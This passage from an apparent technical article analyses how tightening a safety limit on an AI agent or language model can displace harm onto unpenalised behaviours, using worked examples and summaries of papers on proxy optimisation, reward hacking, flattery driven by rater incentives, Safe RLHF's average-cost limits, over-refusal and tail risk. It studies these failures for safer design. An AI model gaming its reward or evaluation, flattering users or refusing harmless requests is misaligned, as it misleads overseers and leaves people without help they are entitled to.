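f = 5.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − ½(4x₁² + x₂² + 3x₁x₂).

Without a limit, the robot chooses 1 unit each of fast driving and pavement driving. Its best amount of pavement driving is now x₂ = 2.5 − 1.5x₁, so a limit that cuts fast driving to 0.6 raises pavement driving to 1.6. The displacement rate is 1.5, and total harm rises from 2 to 2.2.

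In general, for two variables, the displacement rate is how strongly one behaviour substitutes for the other, divided by how quickly the returns to the unpenalised behaviour diminish. Here those numbers are 1.5 and 1, so the rate is 1.5. The rate is above 1 when the robot can keep adding the unpenalised behaviour and still gain from it. This is a reason to worry more about harms that are easy to repeat, such as sending one more unwanted message, than about harms that soon stop being useful to the agent.

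Displacement also depends on which harm is limited. If the designer in the last example had limited pavement driving instead of fast driving, each unit of pavement driving removed would have added only 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 units of fast driving. The numerator of the formula is the same in both directions, so if tightening a limit on one harm raises the other, then at that point tightening a limit on the second also raises the first. The two displacement rates multiplied together cannot exceed 1, so if one is above 1, the other must be below 1.

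A displacement rate of 1 is the break-even point only if the two harms are equally bad per unit. Between A and B, the three-route robot causes 2.5 extra obstructions for each collision it avoids. If a collision is as bad as ten obstructions, that is a clear improvement. If it is only as bad as two, the total harm per trip rises from the equivalent of 1 obstruction on A to 1.2 on B, then falls to zero on C. A designer with that view should either leave the limit at 0.5 or lower it to 0, though lowering it to 0 halves the reward. Choosing a limit therefore requires both the displacement rate and a judgement about how bad each harm is, and the training data may not contain that judgement.

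### The same calculation for a language model

For language models, the formula takes a form that a designer could estimate from samples. Designers usually train the model to maximize reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for its statistical distance from a reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the best policy for this problem under a limit on harmfulness. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp((r − λc)/β), where r is the answer's reward and c its cost, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

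When λ rises slightly, the model becomes less likely to give high-cost answers and more likely to give the others. Chittepu and colleagues show that expected cost falls at a rate equal to the cost's variance divided by β. This variance is calculated across the model's answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. If all the answers to each prompt have the same cost, the variance is zero and raising λ does not reduce expected cost.

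Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, extend the analysis to several safety scores at once. Raising the weight on one score changes the expected value of another at a rate equal to their covariance divided by β. Covariance is positive when two scores tend to be high in the same answers and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. An unpenalised harm h fits into the same mathematics as a score whose weight is zero. Dividing its response by the response of the constrained cost gives

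displacement rate = −Cov(h, c) / Var(c),

with both quantities measured among answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. The weight β has cancelled out.

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a chemistry question. Two contain dangerous instructions but no false claims, and the other two are safe but one makes a false claim. Each dangerous answer counts as 1 towards the limit, and nobody penalises false claims. The covariance between dangerous and false answers is −0.125 and the variance of dangerous answers is 0.25, so the displacement rate is 0.5. If the limit falls to zero, the dangerous answers disappear and each safe answer becomes twice as likely. The share of dangerous answers falls by 0.5 and the share of false answers rises by 0.25, from a quarter to a half, which gives the same rate.

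The model in this example already made false claims, and removing the dangerous answers only increased their share of its answers. Before tightening a limit, a designer could look for this kind of displacement by sampling several answers to each prompt and checking whether the safer ones are worse in some other way. This check covers only harms that the designer thinks to score.

The formula holds only at the exact optimum. Chittepu and colleagues note that their multiplier has its exact meaning for methods that choose among complete answers, but is only a principled guide for methods that steer the model word by word. Somewhat reassuringly, Huang and colleagues report that their theory predicted the safety improvement of trained language models well in experiments. But that comparison concerned the constrained safety score, so a prediction about an unpenalised harm would need its own test.

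### Where the calculation stops working

All these rates apply only to small changes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* gives the same warning about the multiplier, which accurately predicts the effect of a change only if the change is small enough. Larger extrapolations can fail badly, as the delivery robot shows. At a limit of 0.3, it causes 0.5 obstructions per trip, and the displacement rate is 2.5. Extending that rate to a limit of 0 gives 1.25 obstructions per trip, but no route can produce that many, and the true figure is zero.

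The rate can also differ between tightening and loosening a limit. In the first driving example, raising the limit above 0.667 has no effect, because the robot would not drive fast more often than that even without a limit. Lowering it below 0.667 increases pavement driving. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Nonlinear Programming*, Pacaud (2025) explains how to calculate a separate rate for each direction at points like this. He considers such points common in practice, since constraints often switch between binding and slack as conditions change.

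Exact optimality is a stronger assumption for robots controlled by neural networks. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested it indirectly in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by plotting reward against cost for eight simulated tasks. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, from 0.1 to 10, and repeated every setting ten times. If the agents had been optimal, the curves would never have become flatter as cost fell. On a task in which a robot circles inside a boundary, the curve steepens below a cost of about 20, as optimality would require. But for Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Mixing a policy at a cost of about 25 with one from well above 300 would beat the policies around 300, so those cannot be optimal.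 Spoor and colleagues warn that large differences between runs and the smoothing they applied may have distorted parts of their results.

In another of their Hopper results, tightening the limit seemed to sacrifice almost no reward. When the multiplier adjusted automatically during training, agents with a limit of 400 earned an average reward of 1,682.9 at a cost of 357.8. Agents with a limit of 25 earned 1,682.5 at a cost of 24.5, which is more than 90% lower. But agents trained with a fixed multiplier had earned 1,979.6, although their average cost of 428.9 was above the looser limit and both figures varied widely between runs. The agents with a limit of 400 had probably just failed to make use of the higher cost they were allowed. Putting numbers like these into a formula that assumes optimal agents would give a meaningless displacement rate.

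Trained policies can also change abruptly. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the optimal choice from one to the other. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent whose reward is its position multiplied by a number c. The agent should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative, so a small change in c reverses the best policy only if it crosses zero. Changing λ also changes the penalised reward, so it can cause the same kind of switch.

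The delivery robot avoids sudden jumps only because it can mix routes. If its software had to pick a single route for every trip, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.49 would rule out A and send the robot along B each time. Obstruction would go from never to always after a 2% change in the limit, and nobody watching the robot at the old limit would have seen any obstruction to warn them. The displacement rate would still be 2.5 obstructions per collision avoided, because collisions would also fall to 0.1.

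A network that learns by small adjustments may jump to a different behaviour later than an optimal agent would, or never. Fiacco's theorem concerns a local optimum, the best behaviour among similar ones. A robot that has learned to drive through the square may respond to a tighter limit by slowing down there, even after the pavement has become the better option. If the formula were applied to the square, it would give the correct rate for small changes, but it would not predict what would happen if further training led the robot to discover the pavement.

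## What theory says about harms left out of the objective

A designer can work out by hand where a tighter limit sends a robot that has only three routes to choose from. Theorists have looked for results that hold without a list of routes. Most of these results concern harms left out of the objective, but they also answer part of the question of whether tightening one constraint increases other harms, because an agent can increase a harm only if it isn't already causing as much of it as it can.

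### An incomplete score and a shared budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove Russell's claim about unconstrained variables in a simple model. The model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something people want more of. A harm is a low value of an attribute, so noise is represented as a low value of quiet. Overall utility U and a resource function C both rise with every attribute, and only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

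The robot maximises a proxy, a score that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. In the model, the robot can take any path as long as its score eventually approaches the highest possible value.

Under Theorem 1, if a robot settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose the robot has settled while quiet, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor. The robot could give up a little quiet and use the shared resource this frees to increase an attribute in the proxy. Its score would rise, so it cannot have reached its best state until quiet is at its floor.

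The proof assumes that giving up the attribute frees something the robot can use, and that the attribute does not itself help raise the score. Both assumptions can fail in practice.

### When the neglect costs more than it gains

People might accept a trade that drives one attribute to its floor, but Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the trade eventually becomes arbitrarily bad. For every utility level u, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that people value at u or more must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, if the robot keeps pushing the world in any direction, it eventually reaches states that are either impossible or worth less than u.

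If the condition holds for every u, then no incomplete proxy is safe. For any u, however low, utility ends at or below u as long as some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. The proof extends the earlier one:

1. Among the possible states worth at least u, find the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
2. From that state, lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. If the floor is low enough, the new state is possible, and its score is higher.
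3. The highest possible score is therefore out of reach for any state worth at least u. A robot that gets close enough to that score must have left all such states behind.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the condition fails for some u, one attribute can change without limit while utility stays at u or above. They can then construct an incomplete proxy and a path for the robot along which utility keeps returning to u or above.

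*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives an example in which the harm depends heavily on how low the omitted value can fall. People value happiness x and beauty y equally, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and a robot maximizes a proxy that counts only happiness. The best state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the robot ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness still cannot exceed 4.33, and the total drops to about −5.7.

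In the version with a floor of 0, the robot leaves people worse off if the world starts with 3 of each, but slightly better off if it starts with 2 of each. Neth concludes that compactness is too weak to show that people will end up worse off, because a floor may prevent this. He also finds it too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Squeezing utility into the range from 0 to 1 violates compactness without changing which states people prefer or what the robot does.

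He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when the objective leaves out some attribute that is currently above its floor, and losing that attribute completely would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained elsewhere. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that the robot eventually makes things worse. The condition is easier to discuss with the people affected than compactness is, but it assumes most of the conclusion, because a designer who can confirm it already knows that no gain would make up for losing the attribute.

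### A recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Screen space and users' attention are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers build the proxy from ad revenue and engagement quality.

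Suppose the system starts with diversity and well-being at 7 each and the other two at 1 each. The table shows one path it might take.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

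Raising the proxy also raises utility at first, because the two attributes it counts start out low. After utility peaks, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. In the paper's simulations, utility likewise rises, levels off and then drops below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

The loss stops at a finite level because C is a sum of squares. Once diversity reaches 0, lowering it to −1 would use a unit of resource instead of freeing one, so the system has no reason to go further, even if the floor is far below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but that theorem assumes that C always rises with every attribute, and a sum of squares does so only above zero. In Neth's example, however, each further loss of beauty still frees some resource, though less each time. How much harm an omission causes therefore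 depends on whether the agent still gains by lowering an attribute that is already low.

### Ways to stop the slide

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy is the true utility with those attributes held at their present values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But the rule can prevent improvement. In the example, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 resource units at the start, and the other two attributes cannot improve with the remaining 2. If diversity and well-being had started at 5 each, the rule would have let the robot reach the best total of 20. The rule also requires the robot to leave a large set of unlisted attributes unchanged, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

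Their other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the right initial proxy is revenue and engagement. All four sensitivities are equal at the best point, and the designers should switch the system off there.

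This works only if the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices no more of the other attributes than its gains require. A robot that might ruin diversity for a negligible gain in revenue offers no guaranteed benefit, and the safest choice is never to switch it on. The guarantee also holds only near the current state, so people have to revise the proxy faster than the robot changes the world.

Combining the remedies reaches the optimum. At each step the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. The recommendation system would first trade diversity for revenue until each reached 5, raising utility from 16 to 18. It would then do the same with well-being and engagement, raising utility to 20.

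Neth objects that this method requires people to know the sensitivity of every attribute, but people use proxies because they cannot measure everything. His more modest suggestion is to notice when things start getting worse overall, stop, and then look for a better proxy. That would halt the recommendation system shortly after its best point, though it would not guarantee an improvement in general.

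Another option is to limit the agent's capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a proof that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designer specifies that proxy in enormous detail. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximising some proxy specified in modest detail can still improve on present performance.

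Even a proxy that includes everything people care about can fail if it weights the parts wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about. They prove that for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some such proxy leads a powerful enough optimiser there, even if it is the state people like least. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet ends up serving as many meals as possible to dissatisfied customers. If the recommendation system gave diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two attributes, it would finish with a utility of 15.5, above 14.1 but still below the starting value. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not how often training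 produces them.

### What a tighter limit can still make worse

The results so far concern omission, but Theorem 1 also has a consequence for tightening. Suppose the recommendation system has finished optimising, leaving diversity and well-being at 0, and the designers now require a diversity of at least 6. Meeting this requirement reduces revenue and engagement somewhat. Well-being is already at its minimum, so no harm is displaced onto it, and utility rises from 14.1 to 17.3.

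Well-being can suffer from the new requirement only if the system had a reason to preserve some of it. Suppose that contented users return more often, and that each unit of well-being therefore adds half a point to the system's score, although the designers never measure well-being itself. The outcomes are then different:

| Does well-being help the score? | Diversity required | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
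|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| No | 6 | 5.66 | 6 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Yes | none | 6.67 | 0 | 3.33 | 16.7 |
| Yes | 6 | 5.33 | 6 | 2.67 | 19.3 |

In the last two rows, the requirement lowers well-being by 0.67 because the system has fewer resources to divide among the things that raise its score. This displacement occurs in the less neglectful of the two systems. An agent might also have something left to sacrifice because its training stopped early, or because it learned some regard for well-being before the designers set the limit.

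An experimenter who finds no displacement should therefore check how bad the unpenalised harm was at the looser limit. If that harm was already close to its maximum, the comparison could not have detected displacement, and leaving the harm out of the agent's objective is a larger problem than displacement.

### Effort that one task takes from another

Economists studied a similar problem in employment three decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure only with error or not at all. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured results. The worker dislikes risk and finds each extra unit of total effort harder than the last. One of their examples is a teacher whose pupils take a test of basic skills but not of creative or critical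 thinking.

Let k(t₁, t₂) be the teacher's personal cost of putting effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into thinking skills, and let B₁ and B₂ be what the school gains from slightly more of each. The best bonus for test results is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂(k₁₂/k₂₂),

where the subscripts on k mark its second derivatives. The ratio k₁₂/k₂₂ is the amount of effort that thinking skills lose for each unit that basic skills gain. It corresponds to the displacement rate in the driving examples, where the strength of substitution was likewise divided by how quickly returns diminish. The school should therefore subtract the value of the displaced teaching before it sets the bonus. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger. If they compete strongly enough, the best bonus may be zero or less, even though the school values basic skills.

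An employer may do best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home-remodelling contractor whose work is worthless without attention to detail, which the owner cannot measure. Any bonus for finishing on time would make the contractor focus only on speed, so the owner should pay a fixed fee. This result holds only if contractors do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. It does not apply to a reinforcement-learning agent trained from scratch, because a constant reward would not teach it any task.

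The article also considers an employer who bans some of an employee's personal activities during working hours, which is closer to tightening a limit than paying a bonus is. Suppose a salesperson on a constant commission also makes personal calls and reads the news. She spends time on each until another minute of it is worth less to her than a minute's commission. If the employer bans calls, a minute of selling still earns the same commission and another minute of reading is worth no more than before, so she spends all the freed time selling rather than reading.

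Displacement is exactly zero here because every extra hour of selling earns the same amount, however many are added. If each additional hour earned less than the last, part of the freed time would go to the news. Designers therefore have reason to ask how much more of the intended task an agent can usefully do when a limit closes off one of its other activities. An agent that is already running out of useful work is more likely to turn to another unpenalised activity.

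### Measuring more of what matters

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' reasoning to AI. In their model, an agent's work has N separate dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation measures only K. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the N dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. They regard it as undeniable that quality has several dimensions, evaluation is incomplete, agents respond to evaluation and resources are finite.

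They add a more specific assumption about behaviour, that the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the qualities. Write θ for the share of its behaviour that the evaluation drives, as opposed to goals it has internalised. If people give dimension i a weight of wᵢ and the evaluation rewards it at rate rᵢ, the agent's effective weights are

- θrᵢ + (1 − θ)wᵢ for a measured dimension,
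- (1 − θ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

The main proposition is that an unmeasured dimension never receives more effort than it would in the best allocation, and that the work's total value is lower than it could be. The agent's effective weights, relative to people's own weights, are lowest on the unmeasured dimensions. If an unmeasured dimension received more effort than in the best allocation, diminishing returns would imply that every other dimension did too, and the agent would exceed its budget.

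To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an agent divides one unit of effort among three equally valued dimensions, and the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The effective weight is 1 for a measured dimension and 0.5 for an unmeasured one. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights.

| Dimensions measured | Effort on first | Effort on second | Effort on third | Total value |
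|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.633 |
| First and second | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 1.667 |
| All three | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.732 |

Measuring the second dimension takes effort away from the third, but the work as a whole improves. Most of the effort that moves to the second dimension comes from the first, which was getting too much.

A limit has the same effect as the extra measurement. Suppose the designers measure only the first dimension but require an effort of at least 0.444 on the second. The agent splits the remaining effort between the first and third dimensions in a ratio of four to one, which gives the same allocation as the second row of the table. The third dimension loses 0.2 units of effort for each unit that the requirement moves to the second, so the displacement rate is 0.2 in units of effort. The third dimension then receives 0.222 less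 effort than in the best allocation, with 0.167 of the shortfall due to omission and 0.056 due to displacement.

The designers can also tighten the requirement too far. Total value peaks at 1.673 when they require 0.357 on the second dimension. If they require more than about 0.575, total value is lower than with no requirement.

Wang and Huang propose a distortion index to predict where an agent will spend too much or too little effort. The index is a dimension's effective weight divided by the weight people give it. If human raters reward pleasant answers more than people value them on reflection, the index for user satisfaction will be high, and the model will tend to flatter. If designers can inspect how an evaluator works, they could estimate the reward rates before releasing the agent.

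The index is useful for comparing dimensions, because they all draw on the same budget and whether one gains or loses effort depends on how its index compares with the others'. The paper also treats 1 as the dividing line between too much effort and too little, but the example contradicts this. When only the first dimension is measured, its index is exactly 1, yet it receives twice the ideal effort, because the others have an index of 0.5 and effort shifts from them to it. With an index of 0.9, it would still get too much.

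The model also assumes that effort on one dimension improves only that dimension. Wang and Huang acknowledge that it can improve others, as when more careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They expect this to reduce the neglect of unmeasured qualities but not end it. It can also reverse the effect of tightening, since a stricter requirement on a measured quality may then improve an unmeasured one.

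### Does the problem grow with the number of tools?

Agents that use many tools are harder to evaluate because the tools can interact. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality and that a fixed fraction of the pairs add another, such as whether the agent uses one tool's output correctly in the next. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. Evaluators who check five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. Coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number.

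The arithmetic is correct if one accepts the count of dimensions. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion must grow as coverage falls, but their main proposition shows only that some distortion exists. In the square-root example, the loss falls from 5.7% of the best possible value when the evaluation measures one of three dimensions to about 0.5% when it measures one of 100. In the second case, the evaluation pulls effort towards the measured dimension, but each of the other 99 still gets 97% of its ideal share. This small loss depends on the agent valuing the unmeasured qualities for their own sake. If only the evaluation drove its behaviour, all its effort would go to the measured dimension.

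Wang and Huang also argue that one overall score cannot solve the problem because it counts as a single measured dimension. But a single number can depend on every quality. If it summed them all using the weights people give them, the agent's priorities would match people's and there would be no distortion. Building such a score is difficult because the evaluator has to notice every quality that matters, however many numbers it reports. As a direct test, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation ignores.

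### When two scores can disagree

The models so far assume a shared budget. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask more generally whether a proxy could ever rise while the true reward falls. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Suppose people want a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and value the rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which people would prefer. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safer, because if the robot's plans leave nothing to chance, a plan that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for people.

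That safety disappears when the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 on both measures. Cleaning the attic with a probability of 0.5 and the kitchen every time scores 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5 to people. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the robot can use all policies, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Expected reward is a linear function of how often the robot takes each action in each state, so if two scores rise in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

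Restricting the robot to near-optimal policies does not help, because the theorem applies to any set that contains a policy together with all slight variations of it. A cost limit usually leaves such a set, since if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, small changes to that policy also comply. Tightening the limit therefore does not make an incomplete reward safe, as long as some policy can still stay strictly below it. For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

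They caution that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, since training may never reach the policies on which the two scores disagree. The same caution applies to displacement. Suppose a robot can break vases and splash water, and ranking its policies by broken vases gives neither the same order as ranking them by splashing nor the exact reverse. The theorem then implies that the robot could switch from some policy to another that breaks fewer vases but splashes more. Applying the theorem again with the sign of one harm reversed shows that some switch would reduce both harms. The theorem alone therefore cannot show whether a tighter limit on broken vases would lead to more splashing.

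## Limits on averages and the harm left in the worst cases

Suppose a language model answers 100 prompts. A cost model scores 50 of the answers at −3 and the other 50 at +2, where any score above zero means the answer is unsafe. The average is −0.5, so the language model meets a limit of 0 on average cost even though half its answers are unsafe. Unlike the cleaning robot's splashes, the unsafe answers count towards the cost, but the negative scores of the safe answers offset them.

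A tighter limit may not help. If the designers lower it to −1, the model can comply by moving its safe answers from −3 to −4 and leaving the unsafe ones as they are. A limit on the average therefore doesn't constrain other features of the same cost, such as the share of unsafe answers or the harm to particular people. A group that sends 2% of the prompts could get an answer at +5 every time, which would add only 0.1 to the average.

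### Why Safe RLHF limits the average

Limits of this kind became common in language-model research after *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) split human feedback into two parts. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, if the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which fix its zero point between safe and unsafe answers.

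Dai and colleagues first formulated the problem so that every possible answer to every prompt had to have a harm score of 0 or less. They then limited the average score instead, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible answer is safe. The average has the same form as the expected reward, so the usual Lagrangian training can handle it. They also added an adjustable margin, which requires the average to be below 0 by a chosen amount and is meant to control how often the model gives harmful answers.

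The margin controls this only indirectly, partly because of what the scores mean. Each point of difference between two answers' scores multiplies the predicted odds that an annotator would call the higher-scoring answer more harmful by about 2.7. A score of −10 instead of −3 therefore means the cost model predicts with more confidence that an answer is harmless, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. The lower score can still offset an unsafe answer to someone else in the average.

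### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They ran two sets of experiments on Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. In the first, the model's average cost on the training prompts was already below the limit, but nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not improve safety further, while their method reduced the number of unsafe answers. In the second, the average started above the limit. They later added a case in which it started close to zero, and ran each experiment five times. Near the end of training, about a third of each batch of 128 answers was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few under their method.

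They also compared finished models, including some based on Llama3.2-3B. The cost model and GPT-4o judged safety on different sets of prompts, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Starting model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
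| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca, rectified method | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama, rectified method | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Under Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost ended almost 7 below the limit, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe. The model was still much safer than before training, so these results are evidence that the limit on average cost left some harm in place. Peng and colleagues compared two kinds of limit without tightening either, so they did not test whether tightening one pushes harm elsewhere.

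Some of the gap between the methods may come from other differences in training. On Llama, the rectified method used a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. On Alpaca, the Safe RLHF model was one Dai and colleagues had already released. Training and evaluation also used the same cost model, but the rectified method also did better in GPT-4o's separate judgements.

The remedy is to count only positive costs. Training replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so every safe answer counts as zero, however safe it is. In the example of 100 answers, the average becomes 1 instead of −0.5, and the model can lower it only by making unsafe answers less harmful. Safe answers train the model only to be more helpful, while unsafe ones also carry a penalty. The weight on that penalty can rise to a maximum but never falls.

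Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a limit on every answer if the weight can grow without bound. The weight is no longer a price in the earlier sense. No policy can bring an average of positive costs below zero, so the condition that made the Lagrangian bound equal the best permitted reward does not hold. In practice the weight is finite, and 4% to 9% of answers were still unsafe. The method also does not penalize an unsafe answer that the cost model wrongly scores below zero.

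A limit on every answer is much tighter than a limit on the average, so it puts more pressure on a model to comply in other ways, such as refusing harmless requests. The table's helpfulness scores show no sign of this, but they come from a reward model and do not count refusals.

### Can a tighter limit make the worst cases worse?

If a language model follows the optimal formula exactly, tightening the limit does not increase the share of unsafe answers to any prompt. Tightening the limit raises λ, and by the covariance formula for language models, raising λ cannot increase the expected value of a score that never falls as cost rises. A score of 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one meets this condition, and its expected value is the share of unsafe answers. Unsafe answers persist longest on prompts where removing them would lose the most reward per unit of cost. A real network uses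 the same weights for all prompts, so training it to answer one prompt more safely could make its answer to another prompt worse.

A robot is different because it chooses an action without knowing exactly what will happen. Suppose a main road has a reward of 10 and a cost of 20 on every trip. A mountain road has a reward of 9 and usually no cost, but one trip in 20 has a cost of 200, so its average cost is 10. If the designer lowers the limit on average cost from 20 to 10, the robot switches from the main road to the mountain road. This displaces harm within a single cost, because the average halves while the average over the worst 5% of trips rises from 20 to 200.

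*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) looked at the spread of costs in experiments on simulated robots. In one task, a double pendulum has to balance while avoiding unsafe angles. Agents with a limit on average cost prioritized performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some episodes looked like those of an agent with no limit.

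The next table covers three other tasks. In Car Goal and Point Goal, a robot starts at a random position and must reach a goal near an unsafe region, while Reacher uses a robot arm. Each cell gives the average, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of cost. Only 1% of episodes have a cost above the 99th percentile. TRPO is a training algorithm similar to PPO. The PID Lagrangian method is a version of primal-dual training that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel designed to reduce oscillation.

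| Training method | Car Goal | Point Goal | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no limit | 19.88 / 52 / 68 | 16.18 / 52 / 55 | 18.15 / 19.1 / 19.4 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 16.75 / 53 / 73 | 17.92 / 52 / 58 | 9.95 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 / 51 / 64 | 19.21 / 52 / 55 | 6.44 / 12.4 / 14.9 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 / 48 / 83 | 18.24 / 52 / 60 | 5.68 / 10.0 / 10.9 |
| Tail-risk limit | 1.02 / 0 / 39 | 0.93 / 0 / 33 | 7.81 / 13.9 / 17.4 |
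| Sauté | 0.22 / 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0 / 0 | 4.51 / 8.8 / 9.1 |

On Car Goal, the PID Lagrangian method had a lower average cost than TRPO with no limit (13.72 against 19.88) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 68). The mountain road produces the same pattern, but the evidence for displacement on Car Goal is weak. Sootla and colleagues set the limit on the two Goal tasks at about the average cost of the agent with no limit, so it barely constrained the other agents. On Point Goal, the limit was 20, and the agent with no limit already had an average cost below that. All three methods that limited the average ended with higher averages than that agent, which suggests that the averages vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the limit.

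The 99th percentile is also hard to estimate because it depends on a few extreme episodes. Sootla and colleagues report no range for it across runs, and these figures come from training, when the policies were still changing. On Car Goal, the PID Lagrangian method lowered the 90th percentile from 52 to 48. TRPO-Lagrangian, with the same limit, slightly reduced the 99th percentile.

Reacher is a better test because its limit of 10 was well below the unconstrained average of 18.15. There, the 99th percentile fell along with the average under every method, although the Lagrangian methods had not converged. The tables therefore do not establish that tightening a limit on the average worsens the tail, only that a loose limit can leave a severe tail almost unchanged.

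### Constraints on more than the average

Researchers have proposed several stricter constraints. The following table applies some of them to the 100 answers from the start of this section.

| Constraint | Value for the 100 answers | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Average cost at most 0, with 90% confidence | −0.18 (upper bound) | Yes |
| Average of the worst 10% at most 0 | 2 | No |
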